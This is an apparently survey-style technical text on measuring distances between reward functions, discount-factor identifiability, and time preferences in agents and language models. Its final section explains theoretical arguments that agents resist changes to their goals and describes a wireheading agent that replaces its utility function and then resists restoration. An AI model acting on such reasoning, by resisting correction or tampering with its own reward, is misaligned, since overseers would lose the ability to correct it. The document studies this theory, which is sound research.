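
*A general framework for reward function distances*, a forerunner of STARC, treats EPIC as one member of a broad family and criticises both EPIC and DARD for removing only some of the relevant transformations. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) removes all three that preserve the policy order. It is a family of distances rather than a single formula, and each member combines three ingredients:

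- a canonicalisation function c, which must be linear, change a reward function only by shaping and redistribution, and give two functions the same result exactly when they differ only by those operations;
- a norm n, which measures the size of the result;
- a metric m, which must agree with some norm's distance up to constant factors.

The standardised reward s(R) is c(R) divided by n(c(R)), or c(R) itself if c(R) is zero everywhere. The distance between R₁ and R₂ is m(s(R₁), s(R₂)).

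The most practical choice of c is value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. Fix any policy π and let V(s) be its expected return from state s under the reward function in question. Then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = average of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + gamma · V(S′)],

where the average is over the states S′ that can follow s and a. Averaging removes successor redistribution. Using V as a potential removes shaping, because shaping with Φ lowers V(s) by exactly Φ(s). What remains is how much better or worse an action is than π's usual behaviour in that state. The policy needn't be good, but it must be the same for both reward functions.

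In the two-route world, for example, R gives 1 for the direct road, then 0 and 1.5 for the two legs of the halfway route. The second function from the first section gives 1, 1.2 and 0.5 for the same three moves. If π chooses each route with probability 1/2 and gamma is 0.9, then under R, V is 1.5 at the halfway state and (1 + 1.35)/2 = 1.175 at the start, so the direct road's canonical reward is 1 − 1.175 = −0.175.

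| Environment | Reward function | Direct road | First leg | From the halfway state | Direct road and first leg after dividing by the L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes open | R | −0.175 | 0.175 | 0 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Both routes open | second function | −0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Barrier on the second leg | R | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Barrier on the second leg | second function | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.71, 0.71 |

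The distance is 0 when both routes are open and 2 when the barrier is up, even though neither reward function has changed. A distance of 2 is the maximum when both n and m use the L2 norm.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete. Write J₁ and J₂ for expected return under the two reward functions. A distance d is **sound** if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

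J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

So if d is small, choosing between policies by R₂ can lose only a little return under R₁. This holds for every pair of policies, whereas Gleave and colleagues' theorem covers only optimal ones. The proof first shows that a small distance keeps the standardised rewards close on every step. If they never differ by more than δ, a policy's expected returns under the two differ by at most δ/(1 − gamma). So if π₂ has a higher expected return than π₁ under the standardised R₂, π₁ can beat π₂ under the standardised R₁ by at most twice that amount.

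A distance is **complete** if there is also a positive constant L such that some pair of policies, with π₂ ranked at least as high as π₁ by R₂, has a loss of at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂). A large distance then guarantees that some such pair has a large loss relative to the range of J₁. The definition also requires d to be zero when all policies tie under both functions. The proof uses the visit counts from the previous section. Expected return is linear in these counts, so each reward function has a direction in which return rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some policies tie under R₂ but not under R₁, and the gap between their returns under R₁ widens with the angle between the directions.

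In a given environment, any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors, though these factors can be large. Since d₁ is complete, the worst loss, as a share of the range of returns, is at least L₁ · d₁. Since d₂ is sound, the same loss is at most U₂ · d₂. Hence d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁) · d₂, and swapping the two distances gives a bound in the other direction.

Gleave and colleagues pointed out that no distance can guarantee a minimum loss in every environment. For example, if rewards depend only on the state and the agent's actions don't affect the next state, all policies earn the same expected return. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment before measuring the distance.

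### How well the distances track regret

To test whether the theory matters in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated 192 random environments, each with 32 states and 4 actions, and set gamma to 0.95. In each environment they made 16 pairs of random reward functions, some of them rescaled, shifted or shaped, and moved from one member of each pair to the other in 16 steps. This gave 49,152 comparisons, between reward functions that ranged from nearly identical to unrelated. They calculated regret for each comparison by finding the best policy for each function and scoring that policy with the other function, as a share of the range of returns. They then correlated regret with 223 pseudometrics, built from different combinations of canonical form, norm and metric.

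| Canonical form | No scaling, L2 metric | L2 norm and L2 metric |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.618 |
| EPIC | 0.122 | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.125 | 0.782 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.146 | 0.856 |

VAL beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of the 42 combinations of norm and metric, and switching from L2 to L1 norms raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. Dividing out the scale mattered more than the choice of canonical form. Without that step, even VAL did worse than a scaled comparison that skipped canonicalisation. Scaling mattered so much partly because the researchers multiplied most of their random rewards by random factors. EPIC's canonical form also did very badly when the norms were poorly chosen, with a correlation of only 0.052 for one combination.

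All these environments were small enough for exact calculation. In larger ones, researchers have to estimate V with a neural network and the norms from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this on Reacher, a simulated robot arm that must touch a target, with 11 numbers describing each state. They compared the standard reward with four others.

| Compared with the standard reward | Estimated STARC distance | Exact or expected value |
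|---|---|---|
| Same reward with random potential shaping | 0.897 | 0 |
| A second, less valuable target added | 1.257 | small |
| Random reward | 1.378 | about 1.41 |
| Negative of the standard reward | 1.706 | 2 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but their values are wrong. The shaped reward expresses exactly the same objective, yet its estimated distance is 0.897 instead of 0, almost half the maximum. Skalse and colleagues suggest this is because the estimate adds up absolute values, so errors can't cancel. That explains why the distance of 0 was overestimated, but not why the distance of 2 was underestimated as 1.706. A fuller explanation is that independent errors in the two canonical rewards weaken the correlation between them, which pulls every distance towards 1.41, the value for unrelated functions.

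A drift measurement therefore needs a baseline. Before comparing this month's reward model with last month's, a developer can make several copies of last month's model, rescale and shape them at random, and estimate their distance from the original with the same sampling procedure. The true distance is zero, so any estimated distance is error. Only a distance clearly above that range is evidence of a change. On Reacher, the baseline is 0.897 and a random reward scores 1.378, on a scale from 0 to 2. The reward with a second target scores 1.257, which is three quarters of the way from "same objective" to "unrelated". The shaping in the copies should be about as large as the shaping that retraining might introduce, because larger potentials are likely to cause larger errors.

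### When most steps are missing

Estimates also go wrong when the data covers few of the steps that a canonical form averages over. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a ten-by-ten grid, which has 10,000 pairs of starting and landing cells. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different steps, so a recorded dataset may have no reward for the remaining pairs.

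One test of the effect used a problem with eight states, one action and a constant reward, and added random shaping to the reward 1,000 times. EPIC's canonical form should remove the shaping and give the same value each time. The standard deviation of these values was 0 when the data included every step, 2.84 when a third of the steps were missing, and 7.36 when about 77% were missing. The estimate divides each sum by the number of steps in the complete data, so some of the shaping remains when steps are missing.

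SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance) averages over the states that follow one another in the data. This alone would leave some shaping behind, because the states that follow s differ from those that follow s′. SRRD's canonical form therefore has four further terms that make the leftover potentials cancel in pairs. Two of these terms use steps that may be missing from the data, but some of those steps are usually present. SRRD gave more stable results than EPIC and DARD on sparse data. It was also better at identifying which agent a set of inferred rewards came from, in tasks that included the video game StarCraft II.

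Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of this comparison because estimating V can take as much computing as learning a policy, which comparing rewards directly was supposed to avoid. VAL only needs the value of one fixed policy, which can be random, so the objection is weaker for a developer who already trains agents in the environment. It is still strong for someone who has only a log of past behaviour.

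### Comparing rankings of whole courses of events

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances such as EPIC and STARC mainly where a dataset includes the true rewards. Often there is only a person who can say which of two courses of events is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this case. A trajectory is one course of events. The coefficient takes the pairs of trajectories that a person has ranked, ranks them again by return, and measures agreement with a standard statistic, Kendall's tau-b:

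(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts the pairs tied only in one ranking, and Y counts those tied only in the other. The coefficient is between −1 and 1. It can also compare two objectives if a second reward function's ranking replaces the person's.

The coefficient is 1 for x and x² on the outcomes A, B and C, because both functions rank A over B over C. Adding an even gamble between A and C makes six pairs. The functions agree on five but disagree on whether B is better than the gamble, so the coefficient falls to (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Muslimani and colleagues allow such gambles by comparing probability distributions over trajectories. They prove that potential shaping never affects the ranking if all the distributions share the same starting states. It can affect the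 ranking otherwise, because shaping then lowers the returns by different amounts.

In their study of 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, those who could see the coefficient were 41% more successful at choosing reward functions that trained good agents. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the measure from tuning rewards by hand to learning them. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill use the coefficient to score learned rewards for pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway driving against a known true reward. They rank 500 trajectories saved at various stages of an agent's training on the true reward.

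This choice of trajectories has the same weakness as expert data in the maze. An agent that trains on the true reward may never try the behaviour that a faulty reward would encourage, so the fault may not affect the score. The coefficient also ignores the size of the difference in return between two trajectories. It equals 1 if two functions order every tested pair the same way, no matter how differently they would rank other trajectories.

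### Reading a distance above zero

Although the distance between x and x² is only 0.14, x² is quite a bad guide to x in the worst case. An agent maximizing x² is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 36% chance of A and C otherwise. Measured by x, swapping B for that gamble loses 0.24, or 24% of the gap between the best and worst options. In the typical case nothing is lost, because an agent that can choose A will choose it under either function. The best-response distance, the weakest measure that Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider, is zero here because it counts only the reward lost by taking the action that the estimated function ranks highest.

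STARC distances are designed to track the worst case. This makes them useful when an agent might end up with unusual options, or when training might stop at a mediocre policy. But a STARC distance can also be large because the two reward functions disagree about policies that no trained agent would follow.

Developers can also use EPIC to track how a reward function changes across revisions. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models wrote reward functions for simulated robots and revised them after seeing the trained behaviour. Extra rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because most revisions only adjusted the weights of existing terms, and the researchers cite EPIC distances as further evidence for this. However, a distance from a reference reward can't show whether the reference is right. Nine of 67 policies for simulated humanoids earned over 75%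 of the benchmark's own reward, but human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural.

No general threshold separates a harmless distance from a serious one. For x and x², EPIC gives 0.14 while STARC with L2 norms gives 0.27. The theorem that sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors doesn't specify those factors. In a small environment, calculating the worst loss directly is better. For example, choosing by (1, 0.59, 0) instead of x can lose at most 1% of the range, and the EPIC distance is about 0.006. In a large environment, a developer can deliberately change a reward model, train agents to see which changes do damage, and note the distances at which the damage begins.

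The threshold also has to refer to particular environments. In the two-route world, adding a barrier moved the two functions from the smallest possible STARC distance to the largest, so a developer who expects barriers should repeat the measurement with them in place and act on the largest result. EPIC doesn't require choosing transition probabilities, but its result similarly depends on the choice of coverage distribution, as the mirage showed. Both methods use the same gamma for the two functions, so they cannot detect a change in gamma.

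## Changing how much an agent cares about the future

Changing gamma can change behaviour as much as changing the rewards can. In the two-route world, the direct road is worth 1 and the halfway route is worth 1.5 × gamma. With gamma at 0.9, the halfway route is worth 1.35, so the agent takes it. With gamma at 0.5, it is worth 0.75, so the agent takes the direct road, even though all three rewards are the same.

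The switch happens at a gamma of 2/3. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that for a fixed reward function, the set of best policies changes only finitely many times as gamma goes from 0 to 1. A small change in gamma therefore doesn't affect the best policies unless it reaches a value where the set changes.

The ranking of all policies is more sensitive to gamma than the choice of the best policy. Suppose the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0, and consider a policy that takes the halfway route 80% of the time and otherwise stays at home. With gamma at 0.9, this policy returns 0.8 × 1.35 = 1.08, which beats the direct road. With gamma at 0.8, it returns 0.96, which doesn't, even though the halfway route is still the best choice at 1.2. If having the same objective means ranking all policies the same way, the agent's objective changes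 when gamma drops from 0.9 to 0.8.

A developer has to calculate each version's returns with that version's own gamma to detect such a change. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient allows this because it uses only the order of the returns. For the versions with gammas of 0.9 and 0.5, the coefficient is −1 because they rank the two routes in opposite orders. EPIC and STARC both give a distance of 0.

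### Reward functions that agree at only one discount factor

Potential shaping moves reward between steps so that the discounted changes cancel, but only when returns are discounted with the same gamma used for the shaping. The table shows R and two shaped versions of it, both made with a gamma of 0.9. The direct road returns 1 in every case.

| Reward function | First leg | Second leg | Halfway return at 0.9 | At 0.89 | At 0.5 |
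|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.335 | 0.75 |
| R shaped with Φ = 2 at the halfway state | 1.8 | −0.5 | 1.35 | 1.355 | 1.55 |
| R shaped with Φ = −40 at the halfway state | −36 | 41.5 | 1.35 | 0.935 | −15.25 |

With Φ = 2, shaping adds 1.8 to the first leg and −2 to the second. When gamma is 0.5, the −2 counts for only −1, so shaping adds a net 0.8. The direct road is now better under R, but the halfway route is better under the shaped version. In general, the net amount is the potential times the difference between the two gammas, so a large enough potential can reverse the choice however small that difference is. With Φ = −40, a difference of 0.01 is enough.

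This is a problem for anyone who infers rewards from behaviour. Suppose two agents both have a gamma of 0.9, one with the rewards in the first row and the other with those in the third. They behave identically, so an observer who wrongly assumes a gamma of 0.89 will attribute the same reward function to both. But at 0.89 the two reward functions rank the routes in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1, the maximum. The inferred reward function must therefore be at least 0.5 from one of them.

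Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. If gamma is wrong by any amount, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the STARC distance between the inferred reward and the true one. The theorem applies to perfect maximisers, Boltzmann-rational agents and any other agents whose behaviour doesn't change under potential shaping. It requires only that actions make some difference to what happens next. A wrong value for beta, which measures how consistent a Boltzmann-rational agent is, doesn't cause this problem because it only rescales the inferred reward.

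The theorem describes the worst case, which can require strange rewards. If a developer knows that all rewards in the two-route world lie between −2 and 2, the potential at the halfway state can't be below −0.5, because a lower potential would make the reward for the second leg greater than 2. Every permitted shaped version of R still favours the halfway route at any gamma above 0.725. Skalse and Abate also suggest restricting the possible rewards, but warn that the remaining set must include the true reward function.

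### Making up for a new discount factor with new rewards

Changing the rewards can also cancel the effect of changing gamma. Turner and colleagues prove that for any reward function and any old and new values of gamma strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second reward function that has exactly the same best policies at the new gamma as the first has at the old one. The highest achievable return from each state is also the same.

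Their construction starts from those highest returns, V(s), calculated with the old rewards and the old gamma. The new reward for a state is V(s) minus the new gamma times the best average V available at the next step. With these rewards, V satisfies the equation that defines the highest returns at the new gamma. That equation has only one solution, so V(s) is still the highest return from each state, and the agent still chooses the action that leads to the highest average V.

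Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states. If rewards are attached to steps instead, we can offset a change in gamma by adding (old gamma − new gamma) × V(s′) to the reward for each step. In the two-route world, V is 1.5 at the halfway state, so when gamma drops from 0.9 to 0.5, we add 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 to the reward for the first leg. The halfway route then returns 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.35, the same as before.

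This preserves the best policies but not the whole ranking. Suppose the agent can give up at the halfway state for a reward of 0, and a third road from the start gives 0.3. Going halfway and giving up originally returned 0, which was worse than taking the third road, but with the new rewards and gamma it returns 0.6, which is better.

In this small world, another substitution, raising the second leg's reward from 1.5 to 2.7, keeps the exact return of every course of events, because the discounted reward is still 0.5 × 2.7 = 1.35. This works because the second leg always comes one step after the start. If the agent could go back and forth first, the second leg could come after one step, three steps or more, and no single reward would offset the new gamma in all these cases.

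### Which data can separate rewards from discounting

An agent with rewards of (1, 0, 1.5) and a gamma of 0.9 therefore behaves exactly like one with rewards of (1, 0, 2.7) and a gamma of 0.5. No amount of data from the two-route world can distinguish them, even if the agents choose noisily.

Economists have the same difficulty when they estimate preferences from people's decisions over time. For any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, some utility function reproduces the observed choices perfectly. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) traces this result to work by John Rust in 1994 and by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. Because the choices don't determine the discount factor, researchers often assume a plausible value such as 0.95.

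A change that affects only the future can help distinguish the two agents. Suppose the second leg gains an extra step with no reward, so the leg's original reward arrives one step later. The halfway route is now worth 0.81 × 1.5 = 1.215 to the agent with the higher gamma and 0.25 × 2.7 = 0.675 to the other. The first agent keeps taking the halfway route, while the second switches to the direct road.

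The test depends on the extra step having no reward. If the first agent dislikes waiting, so that the extra step has a reward of −0.3, the halfway route is worth 1.215 − 0.27 = 0.945 and this agent switches too. Abbring and Daljord call this kind of assumption an exclusion restriction. In one study they discuss, the expected resale price of a textbook affects what a student will receive later but not the benefit of having the book now.

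Abbring and Daljord show that one such restriction in general only narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, once values very close to 1 are excluded. Many economists had thought it was enough to determine the discount factor. For example, if a change adds 1 to the reward one step ahead and subtracts 1 two steps ahead, its present value is gamma − gamma². That is 0.24 at a gamma of 0.4 and also at 0.6, so the agent's response fits both. One restriction does determine the discount factor in some problems, including those where the agent decides only when to stop.

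*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers agents that maximise return plus a bonus for keeping their action probabilities spread out. If two such agents share a reward function but have different, known discount factors, their behaviour typically determines that function up to a constant. The behaviour of a single agent leaves one number per state undetermined, according to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

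Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, remove the assumption that the gammas are known. Their motivating examples include intensive care units that differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators. They prove that if the gammas are wrong, either no reward function fits all the experts or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may not be the true one. In their experiments with more than two experts, only a small range of gammas allowed any shared reward function.

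A developer could treat successive versions of a system as the experts. This would assume that the versions share a reward function, which is what the developer wants to find out, but their behavior could contradict the assumption. If no combination of gammas lets one reward function fit three versions, something other than discounting has changed, provided the model of how the system chooses is right. Finding a combination that fits is weaker evidence that only discounting has changed, because a change in the rewards may look like a change in gamma.

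### A preference or a planning method

Whether changing gamma changes the objective also depends on what gamma is for. It may express how much later rewards are worth, or it may be a setting that makes planning easier while the agent's success is still measured with a different gamma.

The second use is common when an agent has little data. Such an agent plans with an estimated model of its environment, and a long plan can rely on errors in that model. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a 2015 result by Nan Jiang and colleagues, who put an upper limit on the performance lost when planning with a smaller gamma and a model built from samples. A smaller gamma leaves fewer policies that could be optimal, and so fewer ways to fit noise. Intermediate values worked best in their experiments, and the best value rose as the model became more accurate.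 *POMRL* (2022) calls the discount factor the agent plans with the "guidance" discount factor, and the one that determines how good the resulting policy is the "evaluation" discount factor.

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find a similar effect when the reward function also has to be learned. Let gamma be the expert's true discount factor and g the smaller one used for learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the return lost by the learned policy, measured with the true reward function and gamma, is at most

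2 · Rmax / (1 − g)² · √(log(|S| · |Π| / 2δ) / 2N) + Rmax · (gamma − g) / ((1 − gamma)(1 − g)).

Rmax is the largest possible reward, N is the number of demonstrated actions, |S| is the number of states and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at g. The first term covers errors from limited data, and the second covers the loss from planning over too short a horizon. If gamma is 0.99, lowering g from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the factor 2/(1 − g)² from 20,000 to 200 but raises the second term from 0 to 90 times Rmax. The bound shows why an intermediate g may be best, but it is too loose to choose one, since no policy can lose more than 100 times Rmax. Xu and colleagues choose g by testing candidate values on demonstrations held back from training.

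*Reward Tweaking* (2020) combines a shorter horizon with substitute rewards, much like Turner and colleagues' construction. The agent learns new rewards so that planning with them at a lower gamma maximises the undiscounted total of the original rewards. On one simulated task, this raised the average score from about 3,200 to about 3,400 at a gamma of 0.99, the highest at which the learning algorithm still worked. The agent's code uses different rewards and a different gamma from the original ones, but its designers are still pursuing the original objective.

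If a program stores both discount factors, a developer can see which one an update changed. With a policy network, the developer can only observe behaviour, and a network that takes the direct road may care little about later rewards or may plan badly. Giving the agent more data could help distinguish the two, because an agent that uses a short horizon to avoid overfitting should plan further ahead as its model improves, whereas one that cares little about the future has no reason to.

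### Preferences that reverse as time passes

So far, each extra step of delay has multiplied a reward's weight by the same gamma, which is called exponential discounting. Hyperbolic discounting often fits people's choices better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where a higher k means more impatience. The weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses the example of a gym membership, with k equal to 1. Buying the membership gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and enjoying the benefits a step after that gives 30. The agent can also go home, either at the start or after buying, for a reward of 0.

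At the start, buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The agent has learned nothing new, and its rewards and k have not changed.

The reversal occurs because exercise is worthwhile only if the benefit's weight is more than 16/30, or about 0.53, of the effort's weight. The ratio of the two weights is (1/3)/(1/2), or about 0.67, at the start, but only 0.5 at the gym. To rule out all such reversals, the ratio between the weights of consecutive steps must be the same however far away those steps are. The weights must then be 1, gamma, gamma² and so on, so only exponential discounting is consistent over time. Skalse and Abate credit this result to the economist Robert Strotz, who published it in 1955.

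They define three kinds of agent that respond differently to the problem:

| Agent | How it decides | What it does | Value seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | keeps to the plan that was best at the start | buys and exercises | 1 |
| Naive | replans at each step and expects to follow the new plan | buys, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | predicts its later choices and allows for them | goes home at once | 0 |

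With exponential discounting all three are simply optimal agents. With other kinds of discounting, "the best policy" has no single meaning.

Arguably, the hyperbolic agent has one objective throughout. At every step it evaluates the future using the same rewards and the same k, and its code is the same at both moments. On this view, the naive agent has a stable objective but pursues it badly, because it makes plans it won't follow.

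But this treats "a benefit in two steps" and "a benefit in one step" as the outcomes. If the outcomes have fixed dates, such as exercising on Tuesday and feeling better on Wednesday, the agent prefers the pair on Monday and rejects it on Tuesday. No positive affine transformation turns Monday's utility function into Tuesday's. Dated outcomes are better for judging whether an agent will do what it set out to do, and by that standard the naive and sophisticated agents acquire a new objective at each step. The sophisticated agent treats its later self as an opponent. At the start, it would give up anything less than 1 to make sure it exercises. The same motive arises when agents can modify themselves.

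The resolute agent keeps its first ranking of dated outcomes, so it has one objective in both senses. Skalse and Abate show that in some environments a resolute agent must act differently in the same state depending on how long ago it started. Someone who sees only the state and the action could therefore wrongly conclude that its ranking had changed.

Non-exponential discounting also makes inferred rewards less useful. Suppose two discount functions differ in how much weight they put on the next step relative to the present one. Skalse and Abate prove that for each reward function there is then another that produces the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second. This holds in almost any environment where every task ends within a fixed number of steps. We therefore can't work out what an exponential agent would do from the behaviour of a hyperbolic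 agent with the same rewards, even with unlimited data. A common simplification of hyperbolic discounting uses an ordinary discount factor, delta, and a second factor, beta, that lowers the weight of everything after the present. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that determining both factors requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

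### Measured time preferences of language models

Researchers have begun to give language models the tests that psychologists use for people. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a standard questionnaire that estimates k from 27 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. For example, someone who values $60 today the same as $100 in 30 days has a k of about 0.022 per day. In people, k is stable enough over a year for psychologists to treat it as a personal trait. The paper argues that researchers need to test whether a model's k stays stable when the questions are framed differently.

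*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also calls for checking a model's discount function in different contexts and comparing it with human choices. It says that a different class of functions may describe AI systems better than the ones used for people. If k depended on the context, it would describe a model together with its prompt, and a developer could change it by rewriting the system prompt, without changing the network.

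For some models, no value of k fits well. A model that discounts in the usual way should choose the later reward more often as the extra payment grows and less often as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested this across many combinations of payment and delay, and most models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B often departed from it further than the Llama models did. We can still calculate the best-fitting k for such answers, but a change in it would be weak evidence of a change in how the model values the future.

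Comparing different models doesn't show whether successive versions of one model discount alike. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) notes that people's discount rates fall as the sums grow. If models behave the same way, larger sums alone could make a new version look more patient, so a test would have to use the same amounts of money for each version. The developer would also need to reword the questions for a single version and measure how much k changes. If rewording changes k as much as the update does, the difference between versions is not evidence that the model's time preference has changed.

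## Which changes to itself an expected-utility agent would accept

The sophisticated gym-goer in the previous section would give something up to stop its later self from going home. If it could edit its own code, it could instead give its later self an objective under which exercising is the best choice. An agent with this ability has to compare possible objectives for its future self by what each would lead to. This differs from checking whether two functions are formally equivalent.

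### Why an agent would keep its goals

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on his paper "The Basic AI Drives", argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would try to preserve its utility function. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency goal-content integrity. The argument has four steps:

1. The agent takes whichever action has the highest expected utility according to the function it has now, and changing that function is one of the actions available.
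2. After a change, the agent will act on the new function.
3. An agent acting on a different function will usually achieve less by the standard of the present one.
4. So a change usually has lower expected utility than no change, and the agent refuses it.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an agent that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. Because it still values paperclips, it asks which goal would lead to more of them, and the answer is probably the old one. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot that would resist learning to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

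The argument covers only final goals, which an agent values for their own sake. Bostrom points out that an agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. For example, the delivery agent had no reason to resist its switch from the mountain pass to the valley road.

Both writers accept that a successor with a different goal sometimes serves the agent's present goal better. An agent may care directly about what its goals are, like a person who wants to become compassionate for its own sake. Storing a complicated utility function may also take more resources than it is worth. Suppose storing one clause of the function uses resources equivalent to 1 paperclip, and the clause has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever affecting a decision, in which case it would save 500 paperclips. Its expected saving is 0.5 paperclips, which is less than the 1 paperclip used to store it, so the agent deletes it.

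The remaining exceptions involve other agents. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its utility function and show this to a rival, giving the rival a reason not to attack. It might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will make deals with it. Omohundro adds cases of duress, such as a defeated military system that accepts a partial change of goals to avoid being destroyed.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, reject the argument itself. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but deny that abandoning the goal violates means-end rationality, because the agent never fails to take the means to an end it has at the time. Before abandoning the goal, the agent may be doing everything the goal requires. Afterwards, it no longer has the goal, so it has no reason to pursue it.

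This objection depends on what rationality requires. If rationality only forbids neglecting the goals one has at the moment, an agent may drop a goal without error. But an expected-utility maximiser, by definition, takes the action with the best expected consequences, and it still has its goal when it chooses to abandon it. If abandoning the goal leads to fewer paperclips, a paperclip maximiser that does so has chosen the wrong action. The objection is therefore stronger against predictions about intelligent agents in general than against the theorems below, which assume maximisation.

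### Four options for a paperclip maximiser

Suppose an agent's utility, u, is the number of paperclips it makes. It has enough wire for 100 paperclips or 100 staples. A neighbour that wants staples will give the agent wire for another 140 items if it adopts a mixed goal, under which its utility is the smaller of the two counts.

| Function the agent would have next | What it would make | Utility by u | Utility by the new function | Same objective as u under the affine rule? | Decision |
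|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 100 paperclips | 100 | 100 | yes | the baseline |
| 2u + 5 | 100 paperclips | 100 | 205 | yes | indifferent |
| number of staples | 100 staples | 0 | 100 | no | refuses |
| the smaller of the two counts | 120 paperclips and 120 staples | 120 | 120 | no | accepts |

The agent decides using only the third column. It gains nothing from the 205 because that number is the same 100 paperclips measured on another scale. It accepts the mixed goal even though this is a different objective under the affine rule.

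That last decision depends on the neighbour's help. With only its own wire, an agent with the mixed goal would make 50 paperclips and 50 staples. If the neighbour helps with probability p, the expected number of paperclips is 50 + 70p, so the agent accepts the change only if p is above 5/7, or about 71%.

### Three kinds of self-modifying agent

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into a set of theorems. At each step, their agent chooses an ordinary action along with its next policy in one version of the model, or its next utility function in the other. Choosing the one it already has counts as no modification.

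A policy in this model takes the agent's whole history as input, so an agent can improve with experience while following a single policy. Ordinary learning therefore does not count as a modification.

The agent can make any change at any step and knows what the change will do. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1. The value of an action is

expected utility of this step + gamma × expected value of the steps that follow.

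This formula does not specify which utility function scores the later steps or which policy the agent expects to choose its later actions. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ in these two choices.

They illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with "return 1", which gives every situation the highest possible utility. For a numerical version, suppose that gamma is 0.9, that the agent earns 0.6 per step on average while it tries to win and 0.1 once it stops, and that it can change its function and make a good move in the same step.

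| Agent | Function that scores later steps | Policy it expects to follow later | Value of keeping the function | Value of switching to "return 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one it will have then | present or future, with the same result | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | the present one | the present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | the present one | the one it will have then | 6 | 1.5 |

Keeping the function is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 to all three agents.

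**The hedonistic agent** counts a utility of 1 at every step after the switch, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. No policy can be worth more, so always choosing "return 1" is optimal for this agent, as Everitt and colleagues prove. It may then make any chess moves. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving and stopping anyone from restoring the old function.

The affine rule does not hold for hedonistic agents. For example, u/2 + 1/2 expresses the same objective as u but is higher wherever u is below 1. A hedonistic agent would therefore switch to it if it could, only because the numbers are larger.

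**The ignorant agent** uses the right utility function but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions. Everitt and colleagues prove that this agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in a self-modification. It is therefore indifferent to modifying itself and may damage itself by accident.

The realistic agent predicts that its successor would stop trying. It expects 0.6 now and 0.1 at each later step, for a discounted total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5, so it refuses the change. By the main theorem, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every action it later takes is as good, by its original utility function, as the action the first policy would have chosen. This holds whatever changes the agent has made to itself since.

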